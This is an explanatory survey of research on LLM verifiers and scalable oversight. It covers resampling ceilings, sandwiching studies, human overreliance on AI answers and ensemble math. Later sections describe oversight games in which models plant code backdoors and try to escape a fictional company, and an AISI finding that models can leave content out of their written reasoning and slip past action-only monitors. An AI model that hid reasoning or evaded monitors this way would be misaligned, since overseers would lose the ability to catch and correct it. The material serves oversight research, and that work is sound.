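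A verifier's false positive rate depends on which generator it is checking, so the measured rate can go out of date when a developer upgrades the generator. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that developers should measure the rate on the generator's own errors. A verifier may be excellent at spotting mistakes planted by researchers and still miss the ones its generator tends to make.

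### When a stronger verifier stops helping

Models that were better at solving problems were also better at verifying answers, averaged over all problems. Zhou and colleagues measured verification by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so guessing scores 50%. On problems of medium difficulty, the relationship was nearly linear, with a correlation above 0.9.

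On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy improved a little among the weakest verifiers and then stayed around 65%, however good the verifier was at solving problems. On hard problems in ordinary-language reasoning, verifiers did worse than guessing. On easy problems, models with similarly high solving ability differed widely in how well they verified, so a developer choosing between them would have to test their verification directly.

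Zhou and colleagues used either GPT-4o or the small model Qwen2.5-7B to filter a generator's answers. GPT-4o had the largest advantage on medium-difficulty problems with weak or middling generators. The small model came close to it on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and when the generator was strong. Neither verifier helped much in those cases, so the similar results don't show that developers can save money by using the small model. At both ends of the difficulty range, filtering improved accuracy by ten percentage points or less.

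The 65% plateau may not be a limit for all models, since none of the verifiers is near the frontier in late 2026. Two reasoning models that Zhou and colleagues added did somewhat better. They caught more errors as problems got easier, which the other models had not done consistently, but they still had more trouble with errors from strong generators than from weaker ones.

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested newer models on olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for the small open model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Zhou and colleagues, who used different problems, but they show that verifiers can score well above 65% on difficult mathematics.

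The prompt could affect accuracy more than the choice of model. One prompt that demanded a strict step-by-step check lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points and generally made models more likely to reject correct proofs. With the same prompts, the smaller models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 points more often on average than the frontier models, but the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

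Naik and colleagues found two common ways in which a verifier accepted a flawed proof. It either repeated a bad step as if it were valid, or filled a gap with its own argument without mentioning the gap. One of their prompts uses the second habit by asking the model to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial. With a set of 12 such prompts, the open model GPT-OSS-120B found nearly all the errors in 140 flawed proofs, while the strictest single prompt found only 108. The search for prompts had used those same proofs, and some of the prompts rejected more than a third of correct proofs. Still, the model could evidently find errors that it missed when simply asked to grade.

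### Verifiers from the generator's own family

Developers often have a model check its own answers, or use a larger model from the same company. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025; later presented as *Beyond Solving*) compared these arrangements with verifiers from other model families, testing 37 models on nine benchmarks. It measured *verifier gain*, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the generator's accuracy without a verifier. If a generator is right half the time and 82% of the accepted answers are right, the gain is 32 percentage points.

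Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from a verifier in the same family, and most from a verifier in another family. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from their own family but slightly fewer from other families. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Further training in reasoning made Qwen models much better at solving problems, but it reduced the gain from checking their own answers and increased the gain from checking those of other families.

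Lu and colleagues suspect that strong reasoning models gain little from checking their own answers because they already check while solving, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5.

However, much of this pattern could appear even if models had no bias towards their own family. When a strong model checks itself, it is checking a strong generator, whose mistakes are hard for any verifier to detect. When it checks other families, it also checks the work of weaker models. A strong generator also leaves less room for improvement. If a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, the accepted answers are 32 points more accurate than the full set when the generator is right half the time, but less than 8 points more accurate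 when it is right 90% of the time.

Lu and colleagues' averages do not control for the generator's strength, so they can't separate these explanations. The result about similar solutions has the same weakness, because two models that usually reach the right answer will also tend to write similar solutions. A cleaner test would have one verifier judge its own answers and those of an equally accurate model from another family, on the same problems.

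Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 was not significantly better at finding them than Claude was in a fresh session. This is weak evidence against using a verifier from another model family, because the sample was small and the records of Claude's reviews lacked the original outputs. The errors were also planted, so there was little reason to expect Claude to have a special blind spot for them.

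### When verifying goes worse than solving

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks. This held for multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems.

This result is surprising because, on any question with a single correct answer, a verifier could ignore the proposed answer, solve the problem itself and compare the two. Its verdict would be right whenever its own solution was, so it would verify at least as accurately as it solves. If a model does worse than this, seeing the proposed answer has presumably misled it. This explanation fits the paper's other findings that models were better at accepting correct answers than at rejecting wrong ones and that they missed small errors in nearly correct solutions. Giving the models explicit criteria helped.

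The finding that better solvers make better verifiers is compatible with models being worse at verifying than at solving. For example, one model might solve 90% of problems and verify 80% of answers correctly, while another solves 60% and verifies 55%.

A verifier with poor accuracy can still be useful. Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time and, when used to verify its own answers, accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are right 89% of the time, slightly less often than its answers, yet nearly 98% of the answers it accepts are correct. This is why Lu and colleagues could find useful gains with verifiers that *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* might count as failures.

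Lu and colleagues found that the gains were larger for mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. They also found smaller gains for matrix multiplication, which they attributed to the lack of a shortcut for checking. But a product can be checked quickly by multiplying both sides by a random vector and comparing the results. The models may not have used this method.

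In experiments with invented facts, Davidson and colleagues found that checking an answer was reliably easier than producing one only when the model's exposure to the fact during training fell within a certain range. A model that has seen a fact often enough can presumably just recall it, so a benchmark of well-known facts could show no advantage for checking even if one exists for obscure facts.

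### Why the same verifier does worse on hard questions

The answers a verifier accepts would be less likely to be correct on hard questions even if its error rates never changed, because fewer of the answers to hard questions are correct to begin with. For the verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, 82% of accepted answers are correct when half of all answers are correct, but only 19% are when 5% of all answers are correct.

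The general formula is short. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is correct, *t* the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by *t*/*f*, which is 4.5 for this verifier. If 5% of answers are correct, the odds start at 1 to 19. For 90% of accepted answers to be correct, the odds must rise to 9 to 1, which requires a ratio of 171. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers could then accept only about one in 190 wrong answers.

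When correct answers are rare, then, a verifier that wrongly rejects many of them can be the better choice if it accepts few wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on noisy verifiers, gives error rates for two verifiers. An LLM verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. If those rates held on questions where 5% of answers were correct, about 12% of the answers accepted by the LLM would be right, compared with about 62% for the reward model. The 62% figure is probably too high, because the wrong answers used to test the reward model were made by artificially corrupting text.

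### The ceiling on resampling

A common response to a weak generator is to keep sampling answers until the verifier accepts one. Suppose the samples for a question are independent and *p*, *t* and *f* stay the same for all of them. Each sample then has probability *pt* of being correct and accepted, probability (1 − *p*)*f* of being wrong and accepted, and the remaining probability, *r*, of being rejected.

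For the *n*th sample to be the first one accepted, and also correct, the verifier must reject *n* − 1 samples and then accept a correct one. The probability of this is *r*ⁿ⁻¹*pt*. Adding up these probabilities for every possible *n* gives

*pt* / (1 − *r*) = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

This is the same formula as before. A rejected sample leaves the process where it started, so the tenth sample is no more likely to be correct than the first. If the developer stops after *N* samples, the chance of success is this ceiling multiplied by 1 − *r*ᴺ, the chance that the verifier has accepted anything at all. For the verifier above, with 5% of samples correct:

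| Samples allowed | At least one is correct | First accepted answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 18% |
| 100 | 99% | 19% |

With 100 samples, the generator almost always finds a correct answer, but the verifier still returns a wrong one about four times in five. The first row shows that a verifier can also lower accuracy when there is only one attempt, because it sometimes rejects a correct answer with nothing to replace it. Iyengar found this with an AI agent that fixed software bugs, which resolved 32.5% of issues in one attempt but 25.1% when an LLM verifier had to approve the fix.

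Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, drew attention to this ceiling when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones by making enough attempts. They used the ordinary tests for two sets of programming exercises as the verifier, and more extensive tests as ground truth. For some weak models, even the programs that passed the ordinary tests were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, a gap that no number of samples could close. One faulty program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed because the ordinary tests contained only whole numbers.

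Additional attempts can also become less trustworthy, which seems to contradict the derivation. The reason is that tasks differ in difficulty. Stroebl and colleagues built a simple model from the results of Llama 3.1 8B, in which 58% of tasks are easy and the generator succeeds on 87% of attempts. On the other 42% it succeeds on 13%. The verifier accepts every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. For 1,000 tasks, those figures imply the following:

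| Attempt | Programs accepted | Of which correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 669 | 559 | 84% |
| Second | 146 | 85 | 58% |
| Third | 67 | 28 | 42% |

The share of accepted programs that are correct stays constant for each kind of task, at 96% for easy tasks and 37% for hard ones. But the easy tasks soon drop out, so most programs accepted later are for hard tasks. If the harm from a wrong program equals the benefit of a correct one, the third attempt does more harm than good, even before counting the computing power it uses. In the paper's experiments, when the harm was four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models.

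Later work appears to contradict them because the studies measured different things. Stroebl and colleagues found that weak models produce more false positives, measured as the share of passing programs that were wrong. Iyengar found that strong models do, measured as the share of wrong programs that passed, and presented this as a replication. For example, if a weak model writes 100 correct programs and 900 wrong ones, and 3% of the wrong ones pass, then 27 of its 127 passing programs are wrong, or 21%. If a strong model writes 900 correct programs and 100 wrong ones, and 30% of the wrong ones pass, its mistakes are ten times as likely to pass, but only 30 of its 930 passing programs are wrong, or 3%.

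Because *f* depends on the generator, filtering can sometimes bring a weaker model much closer to a stronger one. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues found that filtering with GPT-4o cut the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. GPT-4o was better at catching the smaller model's mistakes than the larger model's. The ceiling still holds, but a developer can't calculate it for one generator from error rates measured on another.

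Iyengar has since proved a version of the formula that allows for tasks of varying difficulty and several generators, and used it to forecast, from a small pilot, the results of up to 8,192 samples. The forecasts' average error was 1.9 points, compared with 7.6 for a standard growth curve that did not level off. The verifier in this test was simulated, which favoured the formula. With real software tests, the advantage shrank to about half a point.

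Many systems choose the highest-scoring answer instead of the first acceptable one. Their accuracy then depends on how often the highest-scoring answers are correct. Iyengar tested this approach with the combined score from Weaver, which merges several weak verifiers. On MATH-500, choosing by this score reached 86–93% accuracy, against about 81% for selection by LLM judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it reached only about 43%, while a single call to a randomly chosen judge reached 46–49%.

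## Measuring when overseers fail against stronger systems

An overseer's error rate is unknown on tasks with no answer key, so researchers estimate it using other tasks that the overseer cannot do alone but experts can grade.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed this design, called *sandwiching*, in 2021. The name refers to the model's place between two groups, since it is better at the task than the non-experts but worse than the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or their writing. The experts only grade the result at the end.

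In an example that Anthropic takes from Cotra, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice. The model has learned from a lot of good research, but also from outdated studies and bad advice on social media. The group might ask the same question in many ways and accept only answers that stay the same. Doctors then judge the advice, and if it is poor, the researchers change the method and start again. They want a method that works on the first attempt, because nobody will be able to grade a system that outperforms every expert.

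In a 2022 paper on scalable oversight, Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic reported a first, simplified test. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter model, and an answer key replaced the experts. The questions came from MMLU, a knowledge test, and QuALITY, a reading comprehension test based on stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, too little to read the story, but the model had the full text.

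| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People using the model | 75% | 77% |
| People using the model, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone. They reported testing the model in several ways. On MMLU, some asked for definitions before asking for an answer, or presented each option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation between questions. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the story.

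The test was small, with four people per task and 100 questions in each condition. Anthropic hired five people per task but dropped the best performer on each, because those two scored 84% and 89% without the model and so did not need its help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer would not.

They were also overconfident. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the combined vote reached 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, but only 81% of those answers were right. Anthropic concluded that the method was not good enough for high-stakes use, though it took the results as a sign that researchers could study scalable oversight with existing models. Researchers still use *sandwiching*. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-experts are people who want software but can't fully specify it or check the result.

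### Did people check the model or defer to it?

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined Anthropic's transcripts in *Confirmation Bias*. On MMLU, longer conversations went with worse answers, the opposite of what one might expect if questioning the model had exposed its mistakes. People sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they were most accurate when they sent none. The pattern was the same in a replication with a stronger model. On QuALITY, conversation length made no significant difference.

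Recchia and colleagues suggest that on MMLU people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. By rough arithmetic, this could account for the whole gain. Suppose someone knows the answers to 43 of 100 questions and guesses the other 57. With four options each, she gets about 14 right by guessing, for a total of 57, which is what people scored alone. If she instead accepts the model's answers to the 57, and the model is right 57% of the time (its score with the simplest prompt), she gets about 33 of them right, for a total of 76. People using the model actually scored 75. The match is partly luck, because the model was probably weaker on questions that people found hard.

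This strategy becomes less useful as models improve. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same person would score about 97%. Out of 100 questions, she would correct two of the model's five mistakes because she already knew those answers, and accept the other three.

The transcripts do not prove that people worked this way. People probably talked longer about hard questions, so long conversations would be associated with wrong answers even if the talking helped. The explanation also can't account for the result on QuALITY, where nobody knew the answers in advance and the model still raised people's scores by 28 points. On that test, the model could point to a passage and a person could confirm that it existed. The reanalysis therefore casts doubt on the MMLU result much more than on the QuALITY one.

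### Two attempts to help people check

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. The questions each had two possible answers and covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They could talk to GPT-3.5 freely and received tips based on strategies Anthropic's participants had found useful. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answers were right for exactly three of each person's four questions. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it.

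The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports that people were right 55% of the time before using the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by copying the model's answers. Those who had read both arguments scored 73%, which was not significantly below the model's score. The others scored 69%, a significant shortfall. Offering a possible £6 bonus made no detectable difference.

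People answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's answer was wrong. In 20 of those, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people got it to contradict itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. But the overall score implies that they also answered wrongly in about 100 of the 576 cases where the model was right. Reading both arguments seemed to help when the model was wrong, but that was only a quarter of the cases, and the finding came from an exploratory analysis.

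The second experiment gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers worked through 48 questions each. For each question, they first estimated the probability of each answer. They then read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, having been told that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and revised their estimate. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using other AI systems, and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

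The research questions did not help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without them and 75% for GPT-4 alone. Among the 67 people in the first wave, those with the research questions did significantly worse, but the 39 in the second wave showed no such difference. One reason may be that many of the questions were poor. For GPT-4's 12 wrong answers, experts judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

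Researching online also made people in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use. But many participants wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the model and had taken this as support. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes.

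Someone who searches carefully and finds nothing against one wrong answer can reasonably become more confident in it. But if she weighs the evidence properly, her average confidence over many wrong answers should fall. The average rise therefore suggests that people misjudged what they found. This evidence is not conclusive, because there were only 12 wrong answers and the available web pages may have been misleading about several of them.

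Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to these simple methods and to questions with two options. They did not test debates in which models argue over several rounds, and they accept that expert judges or easier questions might have produced less bias. They consider the null results weak evidence about whether scalable oversight can work in general. For future tests, they recommend a stricter comparison in which the control group sees the model's preferred answer and its argument for it. They knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which an oversight method had outperformed this control.

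### Help that makes people miss more mistakes

The same problem arises with models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items related to safety, such as whether a model was lying or an AI agent's plan was dangerous. Groups of three people, voting without help, were right on 62.5% of the items, and Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the items, the groups were right and Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would therefore have scored 78%.

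Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of help. In one, people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and with reasons. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts and filled in the parts where its confidence was high.

| | Accuracy on all items | Accuracy on items the assisting model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 62.5% | 36–37% |
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% |
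| Task split up by Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

Gemini's help slightly improved overall accuracy. But an overseer's job is to catch the model's mistakes, and people using either kind of help caught far fewer of them than before. Their accuracy improved only on items the model had right. Seeing alternative answers did not fix this. On the dataset about lying, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, only 11% of the responses chosen from the list were correct.

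Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not show that the help caused the change. On two of the datasets, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping people, which may have made their help worse. Shi and colleagues also tested automatic rules for choosing between the human answer and the model's. Even the best rule for each setup, picked using the test results, averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a similar difficulty in fact-checking, where the AI was more accurate than a typical human rater, which left people less room to contribute.

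### Test material with known errors

An overseer can reject a flawed answer for a bad reason, and a test that records only verdicts will count this as a success. To check whether the overseer found the actual flaw, researchers need answers in which someone has already located the errors. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of long solutions with expert notes on what is wrong.

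The extended version, *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes how the researchers made the datasets. For a set of mathematics and science problems, they divided correct solutions into numbered steps, GPT-4 planted errors in them, and people checked and revised the results. For harder science questions, 20 specialists, most with doctorates, edited flawed solutions so that a non-expert with internet access might believe them. For another dataset, lawyers, medical doctors and Lojban speakers reviewed arguments by GPT models sentence by sentence. The programming dataset contains bugs that GPT-4 planted and then failed to detect.

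GPT-4 made the medical errors itself. The researchers chose 319 exam questions, about 80% of which it had answered wrongly, and two clinicians reviewed each answer. Even with a median of 29 minutes per question, the clinicians could not always establish where the errors were. Each agreed with the official answer only 51–59% of the time, and the researchers set aside the 97 questions on which neither did.

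Recchia and colleagues asked models both to decide whether a solution was flawed and to name the flaw. On the harder science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at detecting flawed solutions, but worse at naming the flaw. The hardest items were arguments that reached the right verdict about a computer program for the wrong reason. The best model found the flaw in 40% of these, and human programmers found it in 26%.

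Researchers can also use this material for *sandwiching* without human participants. A weak model such as Llama 3.3 70B acts as the judge, a stronger one as the system under oversight, and the expert notes serve as the answer key. This is much cheaper than hiring people, but it does not test human confirmation bias. The planted errors may also differ from those a deceptive model would make. And a Claude model checked whether each description of an error matched the expert's, so some scores depend on another unproven verifier.

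Experts are also losing the advantage over models that sandwiching relies on. The best models matched or beat individual experts on most of the datasets. On the medical one, the best model named the flaw in 80% of cases, compared with 34% for a clinician. For tasks beyond any single expert, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes collecting labels that only rule out a wrong answer, which a specialist may be able to give without knowing the right one. With enough of these labels, researchers can estimate how often a model is right, but they can't tell which of the answers that haven't been ruled out are correct.

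### Oversight as a game between unequal players

*Sandwiching* shows whether a particular overseer can manage a particular model. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, wanted to predict what happens as both get stronger. They treat oversight as a game between a *Guard*, which tries to maintain oversight, and a *Houdini*, which tries to defeat it. Language models played both roles in four games:

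- **Mafia.** Five villagers, the Guards, try to identify one secret opponent through discussion and voting. The opponent eliminates a villager each night.
- **Debate.** Two Houdinis argue for opposite answers, and the Guard decides which is right.
- **Backdoor Code.** Houdini alters a program so that it passes its tests but gives a wrong result on one chosen input. The Guard inspects the program for hidden behaviour.
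- **Wargames.** Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays the monitor trying to stop it. A third model narrates the events and decides whether the AI escaped.

Engels and colleagues matched each Guard with each Houdini and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If *d* is Houdini's rating minus the Guard's, divided by 400, the Guard's chance of winning is

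1 / (1 + 10ᵈ).

If the ratings are equal, *d* is 0 and the Guard wins half the time. If Houdini is 400 points ahead, *d* is 1 and the Guard wins one game in eleven. Each model has separate Guard and Houdini ratings, because a model may be good at hiding a backdoor but poor at finding one.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected a curve with two plateaus. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all, so small improvements make no difference. Above that level, its game rating rises in a straight line until it plays perfectly, as is possible in noughts and crosses, and more general ability no longer helps.

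One test of this idea used a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by bringing the total to 1, 6, 11 and 16, because whatever the opponent adds, she can add enough to make the two moves sum to five. The models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings roughly followed the predicted curve, levelling off once the models had found this strategy. Some ratings deviated from the curve, mostly those of the weaker models.

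As models improved, the balance shifted toward the Guards in three of the four oversight games. In Mafia, both sides improved, but Guards improved faster. In Debate and Wargames, Guards improved while Houdinis stayed about the same. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis improved faster than Guards because stronger models were better at producing backdoors that worked. Guards caught these about as often as working backdoors from weaker models, so the stronger models were no better at hiding them.

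### Nested oversight

A Guard that is too weak to oversee a very strong model directly might oversee one slightly stronger than itself. If this succeeds, the second model becomes the Guard for a third, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. Smaller steps make each contest easier for the Guard, but they require more contests, and the whole process fails if the Guard loses any of them.

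The trade-off is easiest to see when both ratings rise point for point with general ability. Let *g* be the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini, *n* the number of equal steps, and *a* the Guard's advantage in the game over a Houdini of the same general ability. At each step, Houdini's general ability is *g*/*n* points above the Guard's, so its lead in the game is *g*/*n* − *a*. If *k* is this lead divided by 400, the chance that all the steps succeed is

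[1 / (1 + 10ᵏ)]ⁿ.

For a gap of 400 points, this gives:

| Steps | Guard has a 400-point advantage | Guard has no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 4 | 52% | 2% |

When the game favours the Guard, adding one intermediate model helps a little, but four steps are too many. In an even game, extra steps only lower the chance of success, because the Guard is always somewhat weaker than the model it faces. It therefore has less than an even chance at each step, and these chances multiply. With larger capability gaps, nesting can help much more, provided the game favours the Guard strongly enough.

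### What a gap of 400 points means

Using the ratings from their four games and the best number of steps for each, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed across a general gap of 400 points:

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time in Debate, while a player acting at random would almost never win any of the other three games, so Debate's much better result is not directly comparable with theirs.

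The gap is in Chatbot Arena ratings, not ratings in the games. If two models are 400 points apart, voters should prefer the stronger one's answer about ten times in eleven. The weakest model in the experiments, Llama 3.2 3B, and the strongest, a version of GPT-4o, were only 274 points apart. The estimates therefore extend the fitted lines to a more unequal pair than any that played, and assume that neither side reaches a plateau. The true figures would be lower if Guards stopped improving first and higher if Houdinis did.

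The games also differ from real oversight. The Houdinis were ordinary models instructed to deceive, not models trained to deceive. Their backdoors only had to pass automated tests, and a person could often spot them easily. In Wargames, the escape happened in a story, and describing a clever plan is much easier than carrying it out. Chatbot Arena ratings are an imperfect measure of intelligence because they partly reflect people's taste in style.

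The calculation for nested oversight also assumes that when a Guard wins, the stronger model becomes trustworthy enough to oversee the next one. But catching a model planting a backdoor does not remove its tendency to plant them. Somebody would still have to retrain the model and confirm that the tendency was gone, which is another claim of absence to verify. The calculation treats the steps as independent as well, although a whole chain of related models could share the same blind spot.

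Engels and colleagues hope that more realistic games will eventually allow the same method to estimate the risk of losing control of a superhuman system. They point out that the risk would accumulate over repeated attempts at oversight. If each attempt had a 10% chance of failing, a failure would be more likely than not within seven attempts. Their present figures depend too much on the games to serve as such an estimate. The comparison between games is more useful, because it shows that smarter models can make oversight easier or harder, depending on the task.

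### Models that show less of their reasoning

An AI agent usually writes out some of its reasoning as it plans, and a person or another model can read that reasoning and watch the agent's actions. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines a system's *monitorability* as how well people can tell from such evidence what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI is a government body that tests leading models before their release.

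AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) concludes from these tests that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected in May.

One of these properties is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty.

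Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do this over very long texts. When researchers told them to escape a simulated restricted environment, they more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. Because the models were following instructions in both tests, the results show what they can do, not how often they do it in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but an overseer who relies on written reasoning can now miss more of the thinking behind an agent's actions.

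## The arithmetic of combining checkers

When one checker misses too many mistakes, the obvious remedy is to combine the verdicts of several. Researchers call such a group an *ensemble* or *panel*. How much it helps depends on the rule for combining the verdicts and, usually far more, on whether the checkers make mistakes on the same items.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for panels comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out his theorem for a group choosing between two options by majority vote. In its simplest form, each voter has the same probability *p* of being right, *p* is above one half, and the voters are independent, so learning that one was wrong reveals nothing about whether the others were. Under these assumptions, larger groups are more likely to be right, with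 a probability that approaches certainty as the group grows.

Suppose nine independent checkers answer a yes/no question, and each is right 68% of the time. The chance that exactly *j* of them are right is C(9, *j*) × 0.68ʲ × 0.32⁹⁻ʲ, where C(9, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* checkers out of nine. Adding this up for every *j* from five to nine gives an 87% chance that the majority is right, compared with 68% for a single checker.

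Two added voters can change the result only if the existing majority leads by one vote and both of them vote against it. With a one-vote lead, the other votes cancel out and a single voter decides the result. The new pair then corrects a wrong decision with probability (1 − *p*)*p*² and overturns a right one with probability *p*(1 − *p*)². The first probability is larger when *p* is above one half, so each added pair makes the group more accurate, which is why the theorem holds. When *p* is below one half, each added pair makes the group less accurate.

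Independence is a demanding assumption because, as Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, it requires the truth itself to be the last thing that influences all the votes. In a courtroom, jurors can learn the truth only through the evidence they share. If that evidence is misleading in one case out of ten, a jury of a million careful people will still get that case wrong. Checkers who all read the same persuasive but faulty proof have a similar problem.

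### Majority or unanimity

A panel has two error rates, just as a single checker does. Suppose three verifiers judge independently, and each accepts 90% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones, like the verifier in the earlier example. All three accept a correct output with probability 0.9³, or 73%, and a wrong one with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. The last column of the table assumes a hard question, on which 5% of the generator's outputs are correct.

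| Rule for accepting | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Share of accepted outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker alone | 90% | 20% | 19% |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 49% | 10% |
| At least two of three | 97% | 10% | 33% |
| All three | 73% | 0.8% | 83% |

Requiring every checker to approve an output rejects about a quarter of the correct outputs but removes nearly all the wrong ones. For 90% of accepted outputs to be correct here, acceptance has to multiply the odds that an output is correct by 171. One checker's approval multiplies them by 4.5. If the checkers were independent, approval by three would multiply the odds by 91 and approval by four would multiply them by 410, so four mediocre checkers would be enough.

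A panel that must be unanimous rejects more correct outputs as it grows. Ten of these checkers would all accept only 35% of correct outputs. A majority vote avoids this, and as the panel grows it will accept almost every correct output and almost no wrong ones, provided each checker accepts more than half of the correct outputs and fewer than half of the wrong ones. The second condition can fail when the generator is strong. One of Zhou and colleagues' verifiers accepted 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers. Three independent checkers with that error rate would accept 92% of the wrong answers by majority vote, which is worse than using one checker, and 57% by unanimous vote.

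### A shared blind spot

Now suppose that every checker accepts the same 10% of wrong outputs, perhaps because they all learned the same outdated fact. Out of 1,000 wrong outputs, every checker accepts those 100, and each independently accepts 100 of the other 900. Each checker still accepts 20% of wrong outputs overall, so testing the checkers one at a time would not reveal the shared errors.

| Number of checkers | Wrong outputs all accept, if independent | Wrong outputs all accept, with the blind spot |
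|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 40 | 111 |
| 3 | 8 | 101 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 100 |

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives the general formula. If a share *π* of wrong outputs fools everyone and each checker independently accepts a share *a* of the rest, then *k* checkers all accept

*π* + (1 − *π*)*a*ᵏ.

Adding checkers shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged. In the example, the second checker removes most of the second term, and no panel can get below 10%, whether or not it uses a majority vote.

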